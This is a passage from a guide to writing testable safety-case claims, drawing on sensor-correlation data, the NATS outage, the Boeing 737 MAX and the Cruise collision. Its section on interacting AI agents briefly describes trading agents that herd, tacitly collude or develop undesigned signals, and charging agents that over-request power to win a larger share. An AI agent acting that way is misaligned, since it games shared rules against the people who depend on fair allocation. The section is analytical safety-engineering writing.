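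For rare failures, the chance that both channels fail is roughly the correlation between their failures multiplied by the failure rate of one channel. In the rain-at-dusk example, the correlation is only about 0.1. If it were 0.6, both detectors would miss the same pedestrian about six times in 10,000, compared with ten misses for a single detector, so the second detector would prevent only four misses in ten.

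Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to avoid each other's errors. They could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks got worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object worked better, but still fell short of what independence would give. They describe these results as preliminary, and the task was recognising letters, which is very different from driving.

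In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same public recordings of real driving and noted which of 187,544 objects each one found. The last column of the table gives the product of the two miss rates, which is how often both detectors would miss the same object if their misses were independent.

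| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 19% | 16% | 5% | 3% |
| 10–30 m | 43% | 31% | 20% | 13% |
| 30–50 m | 62% | 43% | 35% | 27% |
| Over 50 m | 77% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| All objects | 54% | 40% | 31% | 21% |

At every distance, the detectors missed more objects together than they would have if their misses were independent. The excess is proportionally largest within ten metres, where there is least time to correct a miss. The miss rates are much higher than a working car's would be, partly because the count includes distant and partly hidden objects, and partly because a car that follows an object for several seconds has more chances to find it. The analysis leaves out weather and lighting, so it cannot show whether rain at dusk is a special problem.

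Two sensors can also share a fault that starts in neither of them. A software fault can freeze or delay data before the vehicle combines it, and a calibration fault can shift the sensors' measurements relative to one another while each sensor still appears to be working. Other causes may affect only one sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of direct sunlight, which may blind a camera but leave the radar working.

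A claim about the shuttle's two detectors could read:

> In every kind of scene on the agreed list, including low sun, rain at dusk and crowds, at most one in 1,000 pedestrians within 30 metres are missed by both the camera and the lidar. The manufacturer's head of perception owns the claim. The claim is false if the rate is higher in any one kind of scene, whatever the average.

This claim would be false because both detectors miss one pedestrian in 100 in rain at dusk. To support the claim, testers have to run both detectors on the same pedestrians and count the joint misses in each kind of scene, because separate test reports cannot show whether the misses coincide. If the testers found no joint misses among about 3,000 independent encounters in a kind of scene, they could be 95% confident that the joint miss rate there is within the limit.

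Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough to test each detector separately takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. Testers should also freeze the data and disturb the calibration on purpose, because ordinary driving may never produce these faults during a test.

### A backup that repeats the failure

An input that makes one channel fail will usually make an identical copy fail too. This is why the backup also failed when Britain's air traffic control system broke down on 12 December 2014. *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* (Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) reports an investigation of the breakdown for the aviation regulator and NATS, which runs the service.

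A primary server supplied flight data to the controllers, with a secondary server as backup. Its software had to check that the number of controller and supervisor roles in use did not exceed 193. One check wrongly used 151, the limit for civil roles alone. The mistake dated from the 1990s and had stayed hidden because the number of roles had never been high enough to expose it. On 11 December, NATS added military roles that brought the total to 153.

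The next afternoon, a workstation sent an unintended request to enter a mode for watching traffic without controlling it. The request triggered the faulty check, and the primary server shut down, as designed, to avoid giving controllers wrong data. The secondary server took over, processed the same request and shut down too.

Processing the request again would have been sensible after a hardware fault, because the second machine would probably have been sound, but it could not help when both machines were running the same faulty software. Engineers restored the system to controllers in just over an hour, but at 8.45 that evening they realised that 153 roles were still active, so the same request could have shut down both servers again. Managers then ordered the removal of seven roles.

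Walmsley and colleagues found no evidence that aircraft had come closer together than the safety rules allow. Controllers had limited traffic and made their decisions by manual methods, which did not depend on the failed server. NATS estimated that about 150 flights were cancelled, but the manual methods were a better safety backup than the second server because they worked differently.

It would be the same mistake to count a spare computer as a second channel in the shuttle's safety case when both computers run the same detector. The spare supports the claim "if the main computer loses power, another takes over within 0.2 seconds", but not a claim about an input that crashes the software. That claim needs a different backup, such as a simple brake controller that stops the shuttle when the driving software stops responding. Testers can check the brake controller by sending both computers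 an input known to crash the software and seeing whether the shuttle stops.

### Errors that pass from one component to the next

The shuttle's detector reports where a pedestrian is, a second component predicts where the pedestrian will go, and a planner decides whether to brake. Suppose each has passed its own test:

- The detector places pedestrians within 0.3 metres of their true position.
- The predictor estimates walking speed within 0.5 metres per second when testers give it exact positions.
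- The planner brakes for anyone moving towards the shuttle's path faster than 0.5 metres per second.

A woman walks towards the road at 1.4 metres per second, so she covers 0.7 metres in half a second. The detector places her 0.3 metres too far forward at the start and 0.3 metres too far back at the end, so she seems to have moved only 0.1 metres. The predictor calculates her speed as 0.2 metres per second, and the planner does not brake. All three components have met their limits, but the limits are incompatible because the detector's limit allows position errors that make the calculated speed far too low.

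Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes a similar path. A situation exposes a weakness in a model, the model gives a wrong output, and later processing fails to compensate, which can lead to an unsafe action. He suggests that safety requirements should limit the pattern of errors as well as their number. For instance, a requirement could set a maximum number of successive errors or rule out a concentration of errors on one kind of object.

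Successive errors matter because an average score hides them. Suppose two detectors each process ten images a second and score 95%, missing a pedestrian in ten images out of 200. One detector's misses are scattered, so the predictor can fill each gap from the images on either side. The other misses the pedestrian in ten images in a row, and at 18 km/h the shuttle travels five metres in that time.

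Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, start with a safety target for the whole system. They use a hazard study and fault trees to divide it into targets for the learned components. They also take into account how often each kind of input will occur in use, so a component cannot get a good score merely because its tests were easy. But their measure is the probability of a wrong classification on a random input, and it would be the same for the two detectors above. An author who uses this measure should therefore add a limit on successive errors. For the shuttle, the claim might be:

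> When the shuttle is travelling at up to 18 km/h in any kind of scene on the agreed list, it starts to brake within half a second of a pedestrian walking towards its path. The detector never loses a pedestrian within 20 metres for more than three images in a row. The manufacturer's chief engineer owns the claim. One recorded case that breaks either limit makes the claim false.

The chief engineer is the owner because the perception team cannot change the planner. The evidence has to come from the components running together. Testers should give the predictor the detector's actual outputs, including its mistakes, rather than exact positions. They can also insert errors to find out how large an error the planner can tolerate. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes a framework for this kind of test.

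Some newer driving systems have fewer places to insert an error because they combine perception, reasoning and action in one model. SimLingo, the system in the safety case by Yu and colleagues, is one example. Such systems can also explain their driving in ordinary language. The explanation is not an independent check on the driving, though a passenger might treat it as one, because a model that has missed a cyclist may also leave the cyclist out of its explanation.

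### A model that changes its own data

Engineers often retrain a model on records from its time in service. If people acted on the model's outputs, the records reflect those actions too.

Suppose 100 patients a year arrive at the hospital with slightly fast breathing and a slightly low temperature. Without early treatment, 30 of them would develop sepsis. The first version of the sepsis model is trained on records made before the alert existed, so it estimates their risk at 30% and sends an alert for each patient. Doctors give antibiotics early, which prevents sepsis in 24 of the 30. The year's records show only six cases of sepsis among the 100 patients.

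The hospital retrains the model on those records, and the new version estimates the risk at 6%. If the threshold is 10%, the alerts for these patients stop.

| Year | Estimated risk | Alert sent | Patients who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 6 |
| 2 | 6% | No | 30 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 6 |

The second version would do well on a test that used records from the first year, because those records show a rate of six in 100. Keeping the older records only delays the problem. If the hospital trains each version on every year so far, starting with one year from before the alert, the estimate falls slowly and reaches 10% after five years of successful treatment.

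Burton lists distributional shift, a change in the inputs that a model meets, among the causes of model weaknesses. Here the inputs can stay the same. What changes is the connection in the records between a patient's signs and the outcome, and the model's own success changes it. A claim could use a fixed set of older records as a check:

> Every new version of the model flags at least 60% of the 480 patients who developed sepsis in the two years before the hospital introduced the alert, and at least half of those in each group of similar patients. The alert committee owns the claim. The claim is false if any version falls below either minimum.

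The second limit is necessary because a version could flag nobody in one group and still flag 60% overall. These records must stay out of the training data, or the model could memorise them. They will also become less useful as patients and treatments change. The hospital should therefore record which patients had an alert before treatment, and ask doctors to review a sample of those who recovered. Someone has to examine each case to try to tell whether the patient needed the antibiotics or was healthy all along.

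On the campus loop, the feedback runs through visitors, who learn that shuttles always stop. Suppose one in ten people standing at the kerb steps out in front of a shuttle in the first month, and one in three a year later. Engineers retrain the predictor on the new recordings, so it predicts that more people will cross, and the shuttle starts stopping for people who are only waiting. This encourages more visitors to step out. The recordings are accurate, so checking them for mistakes will not reveal the problem.

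The safety case could set a limit on the share of people at the kerb who step out and require the transport manager to measure it before each retraining. If the share rises above the limit, a fence or a marked crossing may help more than a new model.

### The same model in every vehicle

All six shuttles run the same detector. Suppose it makes each shuttle stop needlessly during 1% of minutes. If the shuttles stopped independently, all six would almost never be stopped at once. But if low sun on a wet road causes the stops, it may affect every shuttle at once, and all six could be stopped during the same 1% of minutes. The average for a single shuttle is 1% in both cases, so a safety case that reports only this average would not show a difference that the two remote operators would notice immediately.

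An update can create such a weakness overnight. Manufacturers usually try a new version on a few vehicles first, but the trial has to be large enough. Suppose the manufacturer has 300 shuttles on 50 campuses, and a new version fails in a situation that a shuttle meets on one day in 100. If one shuttle tries the version for two weeks, it has a 13% chance of meeting the situation. If 30 shuttles on different campuses try it for two weeks, the chance that at least one meets the situation is over 98%. Thirty shuttles in one town would be a weaker trial because they would all have the same weather.

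Putting one updated shuttle on each of 30 campuses makes old and new versions share the road, and they may respond differently to each other. For example, if the old version always waits for the other shuttle in a narrow section, and the new version waits whenever it detects an old one, neither will move when they meet there. Updating all the shuttles on five campuses would avoid this, but it would cover fewer conditions and could stop service on an entire campus. A manufacturer could do the mixed trial first and then update a few whole campuses.

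The claim might read:

> If an update makes shuttles fail in a situation that each shuttle meets on at least one day in 100, the manufacturer discovers the failure while the update is on no more than 30 of its 300 shuttles. The head of fleet operations owns this claim. The claim is false if such a failure first appears after the update is on more than 30 shuttles.

The evidence should include the record of earlier updates, especially any weakness that appeared only after the trial ended. The manufacturer can also put a known fault into a test version, run it on a closed track and see whether the staff who monitor trials notice it. The claim doesn't cover rarer or seasonal situations, since a two-week trial in June, for example, will not reveal a weakness that depends on snow.

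The manufacturer therefore also needs a way to stop a bad version quickly. It might claim that staff can return every shuttle to the previous version within an hour. But the previous version may no longer work with the current maps or sensors, so testers have to check that it does before each release.

The manufacturer could also run a different detector on half the fleet, which would limit the damage from a weakness that only one detector has. However, it would have to test two detectors for every claim, and the results from Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that the two might still share many of their errors. Using different models also gives no protection when an outside problem, such as a blackout, affects every vehicle.

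### AI agents that react to one another

AI agents are programs that choose and carry out actions to reach a goal. Copies of one agent can fail together for the same reason as copies of one detector, but different agents can also cause harm by reacting to one another.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores such reactions in two imagined settings, an electricity grid and social welfare. The patterns in the grid include herding, in which trading agents all make similar moves and unsettle the market; tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to; and emergent communication, in which agents develop signals that nobody designed.

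Darius and colleagues use "systemic risk" to mean harm that could affect a large part of society, but a systemic failure in a safety case can be much smaller. Their scenarios describe how harm could occur but do not measure how often it does. They believe research on the subject is only beginning, so their patterns are most useful as additional guide words when a group lists candidate causes.

Herding could occur on the hospital campus. Suppose 40 vehicle chargers each have an agent that buys electricity when it is cheapest. Each charger draws 22 kW, so together they can draw 880 kW, but the campus supply can deliver only 600 kW to them. At first the agents start charging at different times. Then they all learn that the price usually drops at 1 a.m., and one night all 40 start at once, each within its own limit. The supply cuts out, and a hospital wing on the same supply has to switch to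 its emergency generator.

The hospital could ask the suppliers to make their agents start at different times, but it would then depend on every supplier, including any that join later. A limit on the total is easier to defend:

> The chargers together never draw more than 500 kW, whatever the agents request. The hospital's electrical engineer owns the claim. It is false if the meter ever records more.

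A simple controller with no learned parts can enforce the limit, and testers can check it by making all 40 chargers request full power at the same moment.

The limit makes electricity scarce at 1 a.m., though, and the agents may adapt to that as well. If the controller divides the power according to each agent's request, an agent can get more by requesting more than it needs. An electric ambulance whose agent requests only what it needs might then start the morning with a half-empty battery. The hospital could reserve power for ambulances and make a second claim that every ambulance is fully charged by 6 a.m. To support that claim, testers would have to run all the agents together long enough for the agents to adapt to one another, and repeat the test whenever a supplier changes one of them.

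## Write claims about operators and companies

The shuttle's fire-alarm claim holds only if two operators respond quickly, and the sepsis claim holds only if nurses keep examining patients who look well. Claims about people need the same precision as claims about detectors, but authors often write only that "operators are competent" or "the company has a strong safety culture". Such sentences can hide poorly tested assumptions. After the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, investigators documented what Boeing had assumed about people and how little it had tested those assumptions.

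### The 737 MAX accidents

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. If a sensor on the fuselage measured too high an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS pushed the nose down again if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later.

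On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died.

A faulty sensor reading contributed to both crashes, but it led to disaster only because MCAS relied on a single sensor and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. MCAS had no learned components, but Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond would have been just as important if it had.

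### Reliance on one sensor

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records before writing *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They found that a Boeing engineer had asked colleagues in December 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. Six months later an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not shut down on either accident flight.

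The safety case needed this claim:

> MCAS does not move the stabiliser when only one angle-of-attack sensor reads too high, whatever the size of the error. The chief project engineer is responsible for this claim. One simulator run in which MCAS moves the stabiliser under that condition would disprove it.

Testers can run the test without pilots, using only the real flight software and a false reading from one sensor. The claim would have failed as soon as they chose the sensor that MCAS was using. After the accidents, Boeing announced that MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed. Two sensors that disagree do not show which one is wrong, so the new design also needs a claim that crews can fly safely with MCAS off.

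Testers would have had to repeat the run whenever MCAS changed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser further. Specialists from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and nine other aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which found that the safety assessments had not kept up with such changes. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing cited the system's success in a military tanker, although the version in the MAX differed in important ways. A claim that borrows evidence from an older product should list the differences and explain why they do not matter.

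### How fast ordinary crews respond

Boeing expected pilots to recognise an unwanted MCAS movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and to deal with it within four seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the figure as three seconds, perhaps because it leaves out the time to recognise the fault. Official guidance allowed Boeing's assumption, but the international review team found no studies to support the guidance. The German broadcaster DW reported that Indonesian investigators concluded Boeing's assumptions were wrong even though they were consistent with industry guidelines.

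Boeing tested pilots in a simulator. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement, so the pilots faced none of the false reading's other effects. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to find the stabiliser problem among several others.

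Boeing also had a warning from its own staff. In a 2012 simulator session, one pilot reacted in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. An engineer then asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would be too slow. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 mentioned the ten-second result, but apparently nobody had told the FAA. The rules did not require Boeing to do so.

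Two pilots are a tiny sample, but one slow response is enough to refute the claim that trained pilots always respond within four seconds. A better claim would be:

> When one angle-of-attack sensor reads 20 degrees too high just after take-off and all the resulting alarms are active, two airline pilots return the aircraft to steady flight before it loses 500 feet. The chief project engineer is responsible for this claim. The claim is false if any crew loses more than 500 feet.

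The 500-foot limit is invented, and a real one would depend on how low the aircraft might be when the fault appears. Each of the other conditions comes from one of the flights. The claim specifies two pilots because, on the Lion Air jet's previous flight, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit had helped the crew diagnose the same problem. It requires steady flight, and not just use of the correct switches, because the Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches that cut off the stabiliser's motor, but the aircraft was still pointing too far down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again shortly before the crash.

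Testers should draw the crews from airlines that are buying the aircraft and include some pilots who are new to it. They should not tell the crews which fault to expect, because a pilot who is waiting for the stabiliser to move will notice it sooner.

If 59 crews try this and all succeed, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than one crew in 20 would fail. That may be good enough for a minor fault, but not for one where a failure kills everyone on board. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, as with the shuttle's two detectors. A few simulator trials can therefore refute a claim about human response, but trials can rarely support a claim strong enough to make that response the only protection against a catastrophe. Even if every crew had succeeded in such a trial, Boeing should still have reconsidered its use of a single sensor.

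### What the crews knew

The Lion Air crew could not use the pilots' manual to recognise MCAS. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, somebody removed the information about MCAS from the draft manual during certification. As a result, the FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully understand MCAS either.

The missing claim is that "a pilot who has finished the standard course can recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and explain how to stop it." An examiner could test it by showing a simulator recording to 20 pilots who had just finished the course and asking each what was happening. A certificate of attendance would show only that a pilot had taken the course, which did not cover MCAS.

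Boeing had certified, as a standard feature, a cockpit alert that warns pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. The alert did not work on most of the MAX fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after discovering this. A mechanic could have refuted the claim "the alert works on every aircraft we deliver" by feeding different readings into the two sensor inputs of one affected aircraft.

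Better information alone would not have been enough. The FAA issued instructions on the stabiliser problem nine days after the Lion Air crash, and the Ethiopian flight crashed four months later. A claim about what pilots know can therefore support the claim about how crews perform, but cannot replace it.

### Who checked on behalf of the regulator

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these authorised representatives are supposed to represent the FAA's interests. The engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015 was one of them. The House staff found that a representative's concerns about repeated MCAS movements and false sensor readings stayed inside Boeing.

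Delegation is common around the world, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not think that it compromises safety if the regulator stays properly involved. In this case, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The reviewers also heard of signs of undue pressure on the engineers who were acting for the FAA. A useful claim should therefore concern what the regulator knows and leave open who does the calculations:

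> At each stage of certification, the FAA's own engineers can state how far MCAS moves the stabiliser, how often it can do so, and how many sensors must agree first. The head of certification is responsible for this claim. The claim is false if the engineers' answers differ from what the current software does.

An outside assessor could interview the FAA's engineers without Boeing staff present and compare their answers with the software. The assessor could also search the representatives' emails for concerns about fatal hazards, starting with the email from 2015, and check whether each concern had reached the FAA.

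The House report has a political origin and often uses harsh language, but the international team reached similar conclusions about the FAA's limited knowledge of MCAS. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. That may be true, because the regulations allowed the assumption about pilots that turned out to be wrong.

### Authority and attention

MCAS created an authority mismatch for the MAX pilots. They were responsible for the flight path, but MCAS kept undoing their corrections, and few of them knew it existed. Burton and McDermid observe that increasing automation transfers decisions from people to systems that lack a person's understanding of the context. The person may still be responsible for the decisions the system now makes.

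An author can find such a mismatch by listing what each person must prevent and asking a tester to prevent it with only that person's controls. If a tester in the hospital guard's position cannot move a stopped shuttle within the limit, the claim "the guard keeps the emergency entrance clear" is false. Adding a release handle to the shuttle might help, but training the guard would not.

Over-reliance on automation is a different problem. The operator in the Tempe crash had the controls she needed but was looking at her phone. A camera inside the car recorded her, as Appicharla notes, and investigators used the footage after the crash. A company with such cameras could make a claim like this one:

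> Test operators never look away from the road for more than two seconds while the car is moving. The head of test operations owns the claim. The claim is false if even one longer glance appears in a random sample of 100 hours of video, taken each month from all operators and shifts.

Some operator will probably break this limit in the first month. That could show the company the problem before a crash, which a signed promise to stay alert would not do. The company might then shorten the shifts, add a second operator or let the car brake for itself.

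### One sensor and several companies

Several companies shared responsibility for the Lion Air sensor. It had come from another 737 at Lion Air's Malaysian sister company, and Xtra Aerospace, a repair firm in Florida, had rebuilt it. A Lion Air mechanic fitted it the day before the crash. DW reported that investigators found a calibration error from maintenance and thought Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after faults on earlier flights. Boeing had written the software that relied on the sensor.

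The repair firm could reasonably have claimed that it calibrated sensors, the airline that it used approved parts, and Boeing that its software responded correctly to the angle it received. None of these claims covers what happens if a badly calibrated sensor is installed.

Somebody has to be responsible for a claim that covers the whole chain, and the airline is best placed because it decides whether the aircraft flies. It could claim that "no aircraft carries passengers after a sensor change until a second mechanic has compared both sensors at three known angles." An assessor could test this by fitting a deliberately misaligned sensor to an out-of-service aircraft and checking whether the mechanics find it. For the shuttle, the assessor might instead fit a camera that points two degrees too far left.

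### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, since a stopped car can block traffic or an ambulance, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. The safety case needed a claim that separates the two situations:

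> After any collision in which a person may have been hit, the car stays where it is until someone has checked that nobody is underneath or touching it. The head of vehicle safety owns the claim. It is false if the car moves during any track test with a dummy underneath.

The tests should include a dummy that another vehicle has knocked into the car's path, because a test with only one vehicle would not cover that sequence of events. The claim also depends on having enough remote staff to check without delay.

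Cruise's account to regulators was a separate failure. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles on 3 October. Cruise's staff had planned to show the dragging on video rather than describe it, but they had trouble with the internet connection and did not mention the dragging aloud. The department said it had not seen the part with the dragging, which Cruise disputed. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing both the safety of the vehicles and misrepresentation by the company.

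A promise to be "open with regulators" would not have settled that dispute. A more specific claim could have:

> Within 24 hours of a collision that injures someone, the company sends every responsible regulator a written account of each movement the car made until its final stop. The chief executive owns the claim. The claim is false if the account omits a movement recorded in the car's log.

An assessor could compare logs with reports after minor collisions, long before a serious one. The claim requires a written account because people can disagree about what they saw in a meeting later. The claim can also be checked without proving what anyone intended.

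The pedestrian had not chosen to ride in a driverless car or to share the street with one. A service could reduce injuries among passengers but increase them among pedestrians, and an average could hide the increase. The company should therefore make a separate claim for people outside the car, such as "our cars seriously injure no more pedestrians per million miles than human drivers do on the same streets." To claim that pedestrians accept the risk, the company would also have to show that their representatives had seen the figures and could object before the service expanded, and that an objection had at some point changed the plan.

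### Practice and paperwork

Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations can carry out risk management as an end in itself, without reducing any risk. A policy or certificate shows what should happen, so a claim about behaviour also needs records of what people did.

| Claim | Paperwork | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Operators respond in time | Training certificates | Response times in unannounced drills, including the slowest |
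| Safety staff can stop a release | A policy that gives them the power | Releases they stopped, and each time a manager overruled them |
| Managers act on near misses | A reporting procedure | Reports that someone can trace to a change in the system |

Paperwork can also be false. The Lion Air mechanic supplied photographs as evidence of the sensor's installation, but investigators found that they showed a different aircraft. The FAA later withdrew the Florida repair firm's certificate after concluding that the firm had failed to complete and keep required records for nearly ten years. The firm was certified throughout that time, so an airline that checked only for a certificate would not have discovered the problem.

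Records of practice also need interpretation. A company that has never stopped a release may have excellent engineers or powerless safety staff. An assessor can distinguish between these by watching whether anyone stops a release that contains a deliberate fault, like the one suggested for trials of shuttle updates. A rise in near-miss reports may mean more danger or more honest reporting, so the number alone is poor evidence.

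A single report can also leave out the most important fact. After the Lion Air jet's previous flight, the captain reported the warnings but not that the crew had cut off the stabiliser's motor to keep control. Anyone counting reports would have recorded his entry as a success. A better check is to give the report to a crew that was not on the flight and ask what they would do if the problem came back.

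### Are such claims too vague or too self-serving?

Some engineers would exclude organisational claims from a safety case. "Safety culture" has no agreed unit of measurement, and a company that writes about its own honesty has an interest in appearing honest. Appicharla notes that some researchers object to focusing on management because errors by front-line staff also deserve attention.

The review that Cruise commissioned supports the worry that self-interest can bias such reviews. It criticised Cruise's leaders severely but did not find that they had set out to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. A review commissioned by a company can establish useful facts, but its judgement of the company's motives should carry less weight than independent findings.

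"A strong safety culture" is too vague to measure directly, but an assessor can measure whether concerns reach someone with the power to act. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 49% of respondents did not believe that anyone would address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason why colleagues stay silent. These are opinions, and the respondents may have been unusually unhappy. But an assessor can use them to decide where to look, and could not have learned of them from a policy that encourages people to speak up.

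The assessor needs independent access for this to work. The House staff and the international team read Boeing's internal records only after people had died. A safety case could give an assessor similar access from the start, including the right to choose which records to read and to interview staff without their managers present. Companies will resist because of trade secrets and lawsuits. A confidentiality agreement can address much of the concern about trade secrets, but lawyers may still advise staff to write less down.

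People behave differently when they know someone is measuring them. If managers learn that the assessor counts stopped releases, they can stop a few harmless ones. Records that people make for other reasons, such as vehicle logs and engineers' emails, are harder to arrange in advance. An assessor might choose 20 engineers at random, ask each for the most serious concern they raised in the past year, and trace each concern to the person who decided what to do about it.

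## Choose evidence that bears on the cause

Evidence for a claim about a systemic cause must be able to come out differently if the cause is present and nobody has controlled it. For example, tracing 20 engineers' concerns is worth doing because the assessor might find that managers ignored half of them.

### The test of relevance

The shuttle company's testers stopped one shuttle 50 times, and the operator always moved it within 60 seconds. These results are not evidence that the control room can cope with a fire alarm, because the operator would have passed all 50 tests whether or not the room had enough staff to move six shuttles.

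An assessor can measure how relevant a result is by dividing its chance if the cause is under control by its chance if the cause is not. For the single-shuttle tests, the two chances are equal and the ratio is 1, so the tests should not change anyone's mind. If the control room would pass a drill with all six shuttles 90% of the time with enough staff and 5% of the time without, the ratio for a pass is 18. An assessor who began with even odds should then, after a pass, think adequate staffing 18 times as likely as inadequate staffing.

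Component test scores usually don't bear on the cause of a systemic failure. A detector that finds 99.9% of pedestrians would get the same score even if all six shuttles were standing in the fire lane. Dong and colleagues describe a similar gap in research on robustness, where many methods check whether a small change to one input changes a model's answer, but someone still has to connect thousands of such checks to a claim about a vehicle. A component test is relevant when the component is the control, as with the simple brake controller that stops a shuttle when its driving software crashes.

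Total miles driven are also poor evidence, because very few of those miles are driven in rare conditions such as a city-wide power cut. A fleet of 500 robotaxis might drive 100 million miles, including during two city-wide power cuts of six hours each. At an average of 10 mph, the cars would cover 60,000 miles during the power cuts, or 0.06% of the total. The fleet's record per mile would look almost the same if it had no plan for power cuts.

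Even for ordinary crashes, showing safety through test miles takes a lot of driving. According to *Certified Control* (2021), human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is lower. The paper adds that any change to the code invalidates the statistics. Burton and colleagues call arguments from test miles unfeasible and ineffective, because the data take so much effort to collect and may still omit the critical situations.

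### Count the trials that matter

For a claim about power cuts, the fleet has had two trials, and suppose that it came through both without blocking an emergency vehicle. If its chance of failing in a power cut is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

> Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When *n* is large, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

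| Clean trials | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 150%, which is impossible |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

So the 100 million miles don't rule out a fleet that fails in three power cuts out of four, since such a fleet would still get through two cleanly about one time in 16. To bring the bound down to 5%, the fleet would need 59 clean trials, the same number as the pilots in the simulator. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the exact kind of formula partly because it works for other confidence levels. At 90% confidence, for example, 45 trials would be enough.

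The wording of a claim determines what counts as a trial. A defender of the fleet could count tens of thousands of trials, because 500 cars each crossed dozens of unlit junctions. That count is fair for the claim "a car treats a dead traffic light as a stop sign", although the crossings are not fully independent. But each power cut is only one trial of the claim "the control room can answer every stranded car within two minutes".

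Drug researchers have the same problem with side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has liver damage, the bound is 0.1%. But if only 30 of them were over 80, the bound for that age group is about 10%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Similarly, a power cut counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a delayed ambulance and reported it.

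A 95% bound on the failure rate means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record with no failures would have at most a 5% chance of occurring, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. To claim that, an assessor has to start with a belief about the failure rate and update it with the results.

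Zhao and colleagues' method asks for only a partial belief and then assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose earlier evidence justifies 80% confidence that the fleet fails in at most 1% of power cuts, and the claim is that it fails in at most 5%. The most pessimistic reading puts the 80% at exactly 1% and the other 20% just above 5%. After *n* clean trials, the confidence in the claim is:

> 0.8 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.95ⁿ)

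Two clean power cuts raise it from 80% to 81%, and 38 raise it to 95%. That is fewer than 59, but someone has to justify the initial 80%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on how similar systems have performed after similar checks, or on the verification of a simple safety subsystem that has no learned parts.

Failures are expensive. With one failure among the trials, the fleet needs 93 trials instead of 59 for the same 5% bound.

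### What makes trials independent

All these figures assume that the trials are independent and represent the conditions in the claim. Trials are independent if, for a given failure rate, the result of one does not change the chance of failure in the next. Independent trials can all use the same software, since the software is part of what they test.

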